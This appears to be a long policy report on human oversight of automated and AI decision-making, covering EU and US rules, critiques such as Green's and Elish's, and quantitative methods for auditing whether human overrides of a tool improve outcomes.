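Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A bank therefore can't leave loan refusals entirely to software unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the customer has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the customer can still give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

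The word "solely" could let an organization avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. EU privacy regulators have tried to prevent this. Under guidance they endorsed in 2018, token involvement doesn't count, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 thus generally requires meaningful human involvement, but nobody has to show that the reviewers correct more mistakes than they make.

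Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending and border control, and mainly binds the companies that build them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be "enabled" to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each decision, except when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Two people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though this requirement can be waived for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

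Overseers must also be enabled to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act should regulate the bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. Their concern seems justified, since the doctors in Pakistan followed planted errors even after 20 hours of training. The article does not mention algorithm aversion, the opposite problem, which the radiologists and Kenyan clinicians showed when they neglected good advice.

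Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending regulation published in the EU's Official Journal that July delayed it (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The Act does not cover military systems.

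The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates to 2012 and had its latest known revision in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they do not have to approve every attack. It also requires approval by senior officials for some weapons, and realistic tests of whether a weapon and its controls work as intended. These tests don't have to compare decisions made with and without a person's intervention.

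The directive may already be out of date. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover all the software that leads to a strike, which would matter for cases like Minab, where the mistake began in a database. Congress may also add a rule. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force.

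| Rule | Must a person take part in each decision? | Must a person be able to intervene? | Must anyone show that interventions help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually, if the effects are serious | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Only for remote biometric identification | Yes | Oversight must be "effective", but the article sets no measure of results |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No | Yes, at "appropriate levels" | No, though the weapon itself must pass tests |

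### Green's criticism

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others call for "meaningful" human input. Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight they require. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty or controversial tools look acceptable without fixing them, and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

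In the New York detention case, ICE's lawyers argued unsuccessfully that supervisors made the final decisions, but other courts have given this kind of defence more weight. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, even though the company kept the score's workings secret, partly because judges remained free to disagree with it.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

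This would have exposed much wishful thinking, but such evidence is hard to get in advance. The best evidence that Allegheny County's hotline workers could catch bad scores came from a fault that appeared after the county adopted the tool. A limited trial like Dane County's is probably the most an agency could offer, and waiting for its results does harm if the existing human process is worse than the tool.

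Researchers have drawn different conclusions from evidence that people oversee algorithms badly. Green concludes that governments should be slower to adopt algorithms. In a JAMA essay, Emanuel and his co-authors predict from similar evidence that some tools will do better without supervision. Which conclusion is right depends mostly on how good the tool is, so an agency needs to test the tool both alone and with its overseer.

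### An experiment on discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers would correct an AI that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany who worked in human resources or banking.

The "applicants" they chose between were 528 members of the public. For the hiring task, each applicant had added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. For the lending task, each had received 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return. The researchers trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly, while a "fair" version left out both.

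Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the versions, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed better. The researchers told those using the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair version this tendency disappeared, and with the generic version they favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. They were just as likely to follow one version as the other. A simplified form of the researchers' model shows what oversight would have looked like:

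chance of choosing A = 50% + own preferences + w × (AI's grade for A − AI's grade for B)

Here w is the weight a professional gives to the AI. The professionals gave the generic and fair versions about the same very small weight, whereas someone correcting for discrimination would give the generic version less. When one applicant's grade was two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which makes w roughly 2.5 percentage points. Their own preferences influenced them equally whether they used the generic version, the fair version or no AI.

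EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first part is well supported. But the study compared professionals who had the AI with professionals who did not. If the generic version had chosen alone, it would presumably have favoured men far more than the people it advised did. The professionals weakened its bias by ignoring most of its recommendations, and they ignored the fair version's just as freely. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either version.

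The payments may have discouraged fairness, since they rewarded only picking the best performer. Real companies, by contrast, can be sued for discrimination. Even so, in follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted better guidance on when to override. Article 14 would let people like them reject the AI's advice, but it doesn't specify when they should.

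### Someone to answer for the decision

Some reasons for keeping people involved don't depend on whether they make decisions more accurate. One is that a person should be accountable for a decision to jail or kill someone. If a judge signs the order, the defendant and the public at least know whom to hold responsible.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has warned that the person may be there mainly to take the blame, as a "moral crumple zone". The operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

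The warning fits a later case, in which an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the software had never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. They criticised both Uber's safety practices and the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver deserved some of the blame, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, which is watching a machine that rarely needs intervention.

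People can fairly be held responsible only if they had the information, time and authority to act differently. The Israeli officers who checked Lavender's names had very little information or time, while the superiors who set their pace had more of all three. Records of who chose the tool, its threshold and the reviewers' workload, along with audits that can trace a bad result back to those choices, therefore provide better accountability. A veto over each case adds accountability only where the reviewer has a real chance to spot the mistake.

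Blame also affects how people decide, as the bail decisions in Kentucky and before elections suggest. If officials expect blame for wrongly releasing someone but not for wrongly detaining someone, making them more accountable will make them harsher, so accountability rules need to cover both mistakes.

### A hearing for the person affected

A defendant may know that a conviction on their record belongs to someone else, and a loan applicant may know that an old debt has been paid. Letting people point out such errors can improve the decision, but many would think people are owed that chance even if it rarely changed the result. Article 22 of the GDPR protects it by giving people a right to contest certain automated decisions.

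A hearing serves its purpose only if the reviewer can change the outcome. But the reviewer needs that power only when someone objects, so a right to appeal can replace a veto over every case. Overrides on appeal also tend to be lenient. People seldom appeal when a bank approves their loan or a court releases them, so reviewers would have fewer opportunities to be harsher than the tool.

Appeals leave many mistakes uncorrected, though. If software wrongly refuses 50 people, 30% of them appeal, and reviewers correct 80% of the refusals appealed, only 12 of the 50 people get the mistake fixed. People may not even know that an automated system is making decisions about them, according to the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025). An institution that relies on appeals must at least tell people about the tool, give its reasons, and make objecting easy.

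Some victims can't appeal at all. If Allegheny County's tool gives a low score to a child in danger and the worker dismisses the report, the child will never learn there was a decision to contest. Someone would have to audit a sample of dismissed reports to find such cases. Appeals also take time. A person refused a loan can wait a few weeks, but someone appealing against detention spends the wait in jail. Nobody can appeal after an air strike, so any check that protects people at the target has to come before the strike.

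### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have power over human life and death. On this view, a killing by a machine is wrong even if it kills the right person, because nobody has considered whether that person should die. A milder form of the argument applies to prison. A defendant might reasonably object to losing their freedom because of a points total, even an accurate one.

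This is the strongest argument for involving a person in every case, because neither an appeal nor a later audit gives the defendant that consideration before the decision. But the person must pay real attention to the case. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar argues that human approval gives AI-generated targets only an illusion of legitimacy. Officers who see a finished target profile, she writes, lack the context they need to judge whether an attack is lawful, while software that only presents information can leave that judgment to them. Her claim that AI cannot interpret context is less convincing now that models can read reports and examine images. Her point about the officers is more convincing, because a person who sees only a name and a score cannot consider anything else.

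An institution that takes dignity seriously would therefore have to limit how many cases each person decides and accept some errors. In the mid-Atlantic city, that meant about 24 more people offending or missing court for every 1,000 released. Some of those offences had victims, who also deserve consideration. Supporters of a human decision could reply that this increase is acceptable when someone's freedom is at stake, though few would accept it to have a person decide on parking permits.

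The argument gives a much stronger reason for a person to consider each detention than to approve each release. A court could let the tool release low-risk defendants automatically and require a judge's decision only before detaining someone. That would respect the people facing jail and prevent judges from detaining anyone the tool would release. The same approach would work for weapons if a person had to approve each attack but the machine could always hold fire, much as in Arkin's design.

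### Insurance against a faulty tool

A faulty tool can repeat the same mistake in every courtroom that uses it, while a careless judge harms only the people in one. Allegheny County's workers provided some protection against this when they compensated for part of the fault in the scores. But giving people a veto over every case can do a lot of harm if their overrides usually make a working tool's decisions worse.

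Let q be the share of the time that the tool is faulty. Let g be the number of errors per 1,000 cases that overrides prevent when it is faulty, and h the number that they add when it works. The veto reduces errors overall only if

q × g > (1 − q) × h

If overrides prevent 180 errors when the tool is faulty and add 20 when it works, allowing them reduces total errors only if the tool is faulty more than 10% of the time. Weighting errors by seriousness could change that threshold, since a rare fault might kill people while everyday mistakes cause only delay.

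A power to stop the system avoids most of this harm, because nobody changes individual results while the tool works. Its value depends on how quickly someone notices a fault. The heart-sound experiment showed that people using the tool don't reliably notice faults. Automatic monitoring would catch some sooner. In Allegheny County, an unusual number of zeros in the records might have revealed the problem before many families were affected.

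Monitoring averages won't reveal a single unusual case, like Meehl's professor with the broken leg, so someone still needs the power to override individual results. An institution could allow overrides only when the tool demonstrably lacks a fact, such as that a person has been misidentified, and require the official to record the fact.

Human oversight also stops being a safeguard if nobody can do the job without the machine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI weakens the skills overseers need. They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony" of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve. Their remedies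 include rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important steps. A hospital or court that wants staff to be able to stop the tool and take over may also need them to handle some cases entirely without it, and should include that time in the tool's cost.

### Moving judgment to design, or to a licence

If a veto is often the wrong safeguard, people can make the important decisions earlier, as Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may be carrying explosives and then see one. They can look at how it moves and how near it is to known threats. Santoro argues that engineers can put those clues into a model if they are reliable. A tired soldier under fire is unlikely to do better than the model when the situation is too new for it.

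Either way, someone must decide how many harmless vans the army may hit to avoid missing a dangerous one. Santoro wants commanders to make that decision before the fighting, in line with the laws of war. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of second-guessing each target. He would also spread responsibility across designers, buyers and commanders, using the distinctions that military law already makes between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.

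His argument is strongest in the case he describes, where the operator knows no more than the system does, and much weaker when a soldier can see children getting into the van. Deciding in advance doesn't guarantee restraint either, since Israel's commanders loosened their limits on civilian deaths in advance. A soldier who thinks a limit is wrong can at least hesitate, while software will apply it every time. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a veteran of an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues for human judgment despite the mistake in the title.

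Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in JAMA in May 2026 that autonomous clinical AI should be licensed. A licensed doctor can prescribe without someone approving each prescription because an outside body has judged them competent and can take the licence away. If AI were licensed in the same way, most of the human judgment would go into deciding which tasks it may do alone and when it must stop.

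Both proposals would end the routine veto, but a licence would protect better against an institution that judges its own tools too leniently. An army sets its own limits, tests its own weapons and usually investigates its own mistakes, as the unreleased report on Minab shows. Hospitals can also more easily learn whether a tool works, since they can follow patients afterwards and compare them with similar patients treated another way.

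Software would be harder to license than doctors because a company may replace a model within months, while a doctor's abilities change slowly. By the time the Kenyan trial's results appeared, much stronger models than the one it tested were available. If every new version needed a trial of that size, licensed AI would always be out of date. But if new versions kept the old licence, patients could be treated using a model that nobody had tested on patients. Regulators could let each new version start under a doctor's supervision and remove the doctor's veto once the new version's results were at least as good as the old one's. Human oversight would then be required only while a version was being tested.

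## How an institution can measure whether its overrides help

A regulator has to know what a human veto achieves before ending it. Many institutions know only how often their staff override a tool, which reveals very little about whether the overrides help. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that estimates the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, but that figure doesn't show whether they checked each recommendation and found it sound or approved it without checking.

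Checklists have a similar weakness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are cheap but risk assuming that oversight works. An auditor can easily confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained, but needs a test to find out whether staff catch errors. Such tests are expensive, but a court, hospital or army can get much of the same information from its own records if it decides early what to record.

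### Choosing the yardstick and the costs

Before anyone sees the results, the institution should write down what counts as a right decision. A hospital might use the diagnosis that later tests confirm, and a bail court might use missed court dates and arrests for violent crime. An army might check whether it hit the target described in the order and whether civilians were there. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, people can defend almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best option. Fairness is especially difficult because it has several definitions that no institution can satisfy all at once. The institution has to choose one as its main measure and should report the others too.

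Each kind of error also needs a weight that reflects how bad it is. A court might ask how many weeks of unnecessary detention are as bad as one robbery. Any rule for releasing defendants already implies an answer, though many people will dislike putting a number on it. A legislature or hospital board should choose the weights, because an auditor who chose them could decide the result. If its members can't agree, the auditor can report results for a range of weights, as researchers did in the Dane County trial.

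### The override log

The log needs an entry for every case, including those where the person accepted the advice. A record of overrides alone would leave out the bad advice that nobody challenged.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The tool's advice, version and settings | Detecting changes in the tool itself |
| The person's view before seeing the advice | Finding out whether the advice changed anyone's mind |
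| The final decision, including what replaced the advice | Comparing the two options |
| The reason, and any fact the tool lacked | Checking later whether the fact was true |
| Time spent, and any warning the person went past | Identifying approvals too quick to be real checks |
| The outcome, when someone learns it | Establishing who was right |

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes a log for clinical AI in which clinicians need only one or two clicks to record why they rejected a recommendation, because those who see dozens of recommendations an hour can't spend even ten seconds on each. The log would also link each rejected recommendation to what the clinician did instead and to what later happened to the patient. Engineers should build these links before the system is used with its first patient.

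The reasons staff can select when they override a tool have to explain why they did it. The codes transplant staff entered for skipped patients mostly recorded that someone wanted to place the organ quickly, not why. Better options would be "the record is wrong", "I know something the tool doesn't" and "I weigh the same facts differently". An auditor could then check the claimed facts and see whether overrides based on new facts turn out better than those based on weighing the same facts differently.

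Some edits change only the wording of an AI's decision, so they are not overrides. A doctor who rewrites an AI's letter in kinder words has still accepted the AI's decision. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for recording people's work with AI agents, includes a flag for whether a person improved the wording of a decision or replaced the decision itself. The protocol treats frequent replacements as a sign that the agent decides badly, but this assumes that the people are right, which is what an institution needs to find out.

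Asking people for their own view before showing them the tool's advice takes time, and in the heart-sound experiment it did not protect them from bad advice. It is still useful for measurement, so an institution could do it in a random tenth of cases. The institution should not give the person's answer to the tool, since GPT-4's diagnoses moved towards those of clinicians when it was given theirs first.

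When managers change a tool's settings, they should keep the old version running in the background. At ICE, records from the old version would have shown how often officers were detaining people it would have recommended for release.

### A worked example and the break-even rule

Suppose that a tool gives yes-or-no advice in 1,000 cases and is right in 850 of them. Staff override it 100 times:

| | Tool was wrong | Tool was right | Total |
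|---|---|---|---|
| Staff overrode it | 30 (fixed) | 70 (spoiled) | 100 |
| Staff accepted it | 120 | 780 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The final decision is right in 810 cases, so the overrides lower accuracy from 85% to 81%. If all mistakes are equally bad, the institution would do better to follow the tool.

Now suppose that each fix prevents five times as much harm as each spoiled case causes. For example, a fix might catch a cancer that the tool missed, while a spoiled case sends a healthy person for an unnecessary scan. The fixes then prevent 150 units of harm and the spoiled cases add 70, so the overrides reduce harm overall even though they make the decisions less accurate.

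Let r be the share of overrides that hit wrong advice, B the harm that each fix prevents, and H the harm that each spoiled case causes. Overrides do more good than harm if

r × B > (1 − r) × H

which means

r > H / (H + B)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the break-even share is one half. In the cancer example, it is 1 / (1 + 5), or one sixth. The staff's actual share is 30%, which falls between these values, so whether their overrides help depends on how much worse the institution considers one mistake than the other.

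This rule is easy to apply because it requires outcomes only for the cases that staff overrode. As stated, it works only when each case has two possible answers. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another has neither fixed a wrong answer nor spoiled a right one, so the log would need a third category.

If 770 of the staff's first views were right, the final decisions were more accurate (81%) than those first views (77%) but less accurate than the tool (85%). A vendor could then truthfully claim that the tool helps staff, and a critic that staff make the tool's decisions worse.

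### Skill at spotting bad advice and readiness to override

Overrides can do harm because staff can't tell good advice from bad, or because they override too readily. Staff can also override too rarely. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people notice faint signals, separates their skill at telling good advice from bad from their readiness to override. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

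Treat wrong advice as the signal. The hit rate is the share of wrong advice that staff override, here 30 of 150, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of right advice that they override, here 70 of 850, or about 8%. The function z turns each share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Skill, written d′, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = −0.84 + 1.39 = 0.55

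and readiness, written c, is

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] = 1.12

A d′ of zero means staff override right and wrong advice at the same rate. A positive c means they are reluctant to override, and a negative c means they are eager to.

Suppose staff with the same skill became less reluctant to override, and c fell to 0.5. They would fix about 62 mistakes and spoil about 187 right answers. Accuracy would fall to roughly 73%, but if fixing a mistake counted five times as much as spoiling a right answer, the net benefit would rise from 80 units to about 120. Under that weighting, the staff in the example override too rarely. If all mistakes were equally bad, people with so little skill should almost never override. The best threshold depends on the value of each outcome, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes, so staff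 can't choose it well until the institution has set those values.

Better training or information may raise d′, while instructions and incentives mostly change c. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), studies of accuracy and agreement can miss a change in how much evidence people require before rejecting advice. Two screen designs might produce the same accuracy while one makes staff much more willing to reject advice.

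In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to ten sets of decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and predictions of rearrest. When the AI disagreed with a person and was wrong, people kept their own answer 80% of the time. When it disagreed and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. They mostly kept their first answer whether the AI was right or wrong, so the 80% alone doesn't show healthy scepticism. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment that found even less skill, in which people monitoring a tool were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

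### Learning the outcomes nobody saw

These calculations require knowing whether the human or the AI was right, which the selective labels problem often prevents. Several methods can partly make up for the missing information, but each depends on an assumption.

If a court assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can learn from the more lenient judges' releases, as they did for the same-rate comparison in the mid-Atlantic city. This method assumes that judges affect outcomes only through the decision to release or detain. If lenient judges also order more drug treatment, the treatment may account for part of the result.

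A computer can also show the advice in a random half of cases and hide it in the rest, as a clerk did with the printouts in Dane County. It should record the hidden advice so that researchers can compare cases with the same advice, shown and hidden. The comparison assumes that seeing advice in one case doesn't affect how a person decides the next. It measures only the effect of showing the advice, because a person makes every decision.

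An institution could measure the effect of the overrides themselves by having a computer occasionally pick one at random and let the tool's advice stand instead. This would be defensible only if both options were lawful and little was at stake, so a tax office could do it when choosing which small returns to check, but no hospital should do it with chemotherapy doses.

Some decisions, such as college admissions, have no right answer to check against. An institution can still test whether arbitrary differences between scores sway its staff by randomising which of two equally accurate models supplies the scores they see, as Lee and colleagues did. This way, nobody gets a score from a model known to be worse.

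In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without seeing the tool's advice or the first decision. This suits X-rays and written reports, where the file contains most of the evidence. The EDPS paper contrasts blind review with sequential review, in which the second person sees the first decision and may be influenced by it.

Reviewers probably share some of the tool's mistakes, which makes blind review a weaker check. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the first person correctly disagreed with the AI, an independent second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The cases a machine gets wrong often mislead people too, so a reviewer's agreement with the tool doesn't prove that the answer is right.

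An agency usually has the resources to review only a sample of cases. It should choose more of the high-risk and uncertain cases, include every group the tool affects, and then weight the results so that the extra cases don't distort the totals. People outside the sample still get no correction, so this review is much more useful for measuring mistakes than for preventing them.

### Planted test cases

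Airports have long tested their baggage screeners with false threats. Software adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. If the screener does, the software reveals the test, and the screener checks the bag again without the false image. A hospital could similarly plant wrong recommendations and record whether staff override them, as long as it revealed each one before anybody acted on it.

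Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Results on the planted images predicted results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that planted cases can measure real skill.

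The tests need many cases per person. About 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in screeners' scores came from real differences between them. That is enough for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, the researchers recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. A standard formula gives the reliability of a test that is k times as long as one with reliability R:

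new reliability = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images, and reaching 0.9 about 390.

Judges see far fewer cases than airport screeners see images. The airport added false threats to 2.9% of its images. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study averaged about 180 cases a year, so at that rate a judge would take about 19 years to see 100 planted scores. A court would do better to test judges on batches of old cases with some of the scores altered. But people miss more threats when threats are rare, so a judge who knows that half the scores in a batch are wrong will probably do better on the test than at work.

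Staff may also recognise planted test cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that 34% of planted images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to bags. Staff who learn to spot these flaws may get better at the test without getting better at finding real threats.

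A planted error must also be possible to catch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the relevant clues are available in time from whether the overseer can detect them. If a hospital plants a wrong diagnosis but nothing in the patient's file contradicts it, a doctor who accepts it hasn't shown poor judgment.

The airport's system recorded only whether screeners found the planted threats. An institution that rewarded staff on that score alone would encourage them to reject everything. The test therefore also needs some good advice that looks surprising, so the institution can count how often staff wrongly reject it.

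### Repeated use, small numbers and staff who know they are being watched

People may treat a tool differently after six months than on the first day. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with this. They propose randomising people instead of cases, because habits carry over from one case to the next. Some people always have the tool, some never have it, and others gain or lose it partway through.

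Suppose that the four groups have these results after six months:

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 80% |
| Received it that day | 86% |
| Had it from the start | 82% |
| Had it from the start and lost it that day | 77% |

The tool's immediate effect is a gain of 6 percentage points, but habit has removed 4 of them, leaving a gain of 2. People who lost the tool did 3 points worse than those who never had it, which suggests they had lost some skill. A one-day trial would have shown only the 6-point gain. This design needs many people, so a hospital with a dozen radiologists may have to settle for comparing those who always have the tool with those who never do.

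Small numbers make it even harder to judge individuals. In the worked example, 30 of 100 overrides were right. Allowing for chance, the true share could be from 22% to 40%, which is clearly below one half and above one sixth. But if one employee makes ten overrides and three are right, the range is 11% to 60%. That employee's overrides might be right often enough to continue under both sets of costs, or so rarely that they should stop under both.

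Recording overrides also changes how employees behave. If they must give a reason for each override, some will accept advice they doubt to save time, and others will use their discretion where nobody records it. Lee and colleagues cite fieldwork in a police department and a criminal court, where staff who adopted algorithmic tools tended to shift their discretion to less visible parts of their work. Pretrial officers in Virginia could influence scores by deciding what counted as a job. An auditor could look for this by checking whether recorded employment suddenly rises after the institution starts logging overrides.

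Staff will also write defensive entries if managers use the log mainly to punish them. The EDPS paper recommends looking for the root cause of a failure, such as too many alerts, instead of blaming the person who missed one. Managers could use individual results only for training until there are enough cases to make those results reliable. They still need a way to deal with someone whose overrides are consistently harmful. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, recommends a process for re-examining and reversing a "rogue" reviewer's decisions.

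### When outcomes are rare or secret

An army may hit the wrong building only once in several hundred strikes, and may not learn who was inside, so a clean record proves little. Even if one strike in 100 caused a disaster, the army would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 strikes without one. It needs evidence from situations that are more common than disasters.

Recorded data can provide some evidence of whether overrides help. A military could replay recordings like the Vincennes tapes to other crews, pausing to ask what they think the aircraft is and whether they would fire. It should change the details of famous cases and mix in ordinary flights, so that crews don't expect every replay to end in a mistake. Crews will probably do better in a quiet room than in battle, so replays are better for exposing a confusing display than for predicting how often crews will make mistakes in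 combat.

Exercises can test reviewers with planted errors and time pressure. Before a war, staff could put several former bases that are now schools or clinics into a practice target list and count how many the reviewers remove. One group could work at a normal pace, and another at the pace planned for the first day of the war. To learn when commanders bypass warnings about old intelligence, staff could attach these warnings to some entries that are out of date and some that are still correct. They would have to run the exercise on a separate copy of the database, so that a planted target could never reach a real strike list.

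Near misses, such as strikes that somebody stopped at the last minute and warnings that commanders bypassed without causing harm, are another source of evidence. If the final check catches most of the mistakes, the earlier checks aren't working. A unit that reports many near misses may be more honest rather than more careless, so commanders shouldn't rank units by the number they report.

After a serious mistake, the investigators should come from outside the chain of command. They need the original log, so the system could automatically copy it to an outside inspector when a strike occurs, before anyone can edit it. Inspectors with security clearance can read the details and publish the totals, so secrecy needn't prevent this. They should also examine a random sample of ordinary strikes. If they study only disasters, they may find that commanders bypassed a warning before every one, but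 they won't learn how often commanders bypass warnings safely.

### What to do with the results

Poor results don't always mean that staff should lose the power to override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four things an overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. In the paper's workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An institution that sets a similar pace should reduce the workload and measure again before blaming its staff.

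An institution should keep allowing overrides if the share that reject wrong advice is above the break-even share, even after accounting for chance. If the share is clearly below break-even, the institution has several alternatives to a complete ban.

The institution can allow overrides in one direction only. Suppose that 40 of the 100 overrides in the worked example were lenient and fixed 22 mistakes, while the other 60 were harsher and fixed only eight, or 13%, which is below even the one-sixth threshold. If the institution allowed only lenient overrides, accuracy would be 85.4%, slightly better than the tool alone. But with just 60 harsher overrides, the evidence against them would be strong if fixed mistakes and new ones counted equally, and weak if fixes counted five times as much. The institution should also weigh mistakes in each direction separately, since wrongly detaining someone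 and wrongly releasing someone do different kinds of harm.

It can also require a second signature. This may do little if the second person sees the first decision and shares the same bias, and ICE supervisors made their office harsher by blocking releases. Berger and colleagues tested a different arrangement, in which one person and the AI decide independently and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If p is each person's accuracy, a is the AI's, and their mistakes are unrelated, the combined accuracy is

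p × a + p² × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × a × p

The three terms cover cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, people who are right 80% of the time would raise accuracy to 91%, while people who are right 70% of the time would leave it at about 85%. Real gains will be smaller when people and the AI make the same mistakes. This method did better than ordinary AI advice on all ten sets of decisions, by about 4.5 points on average. It needed the second person in between 22% and 49% of cases, which might be more than a busy hospital can provide.

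If a few employees override well, the institution can limit the power to them and let everyone else refer cases to them. It should choose them using one set of cases and confirm their performance on another, because otherwise it may pick people who were just lucky. Good performers can also serve as tiebreakers. In Berger and colleagues' data, the least accurate people did 17 points better with a top performer breaking ties than with ordinary AI advice.

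If the correct overrides have a common cause, the best response is to fix the tool. Perhaps 20 of the 30 correct overrides involved records that mixed up two people with the same name. Correcting the records would help everyone affected by the mix-ups, including people whose cases the staff didn't notice. But engineers should be careful about training a new version on the overrides, because 70 of the 100 in this example would teach it a mistake.

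The institution should then repeat the measurement, because a better tool leaves fewer errors for staff to fix. Suppose repairs raise the tool's accuracy from 85% to 95%, and staff still override 20% of its wrong advice and about 8% of its right advice. In 1,000 cases, they would now fix 10 mistakes and spoil about 78 right answers, so only 11% of their overrides would correct wrong advice. If fixing a mistake counts five times as much as spoiling a right answer, overrides that helped before the repairs would now do harm.
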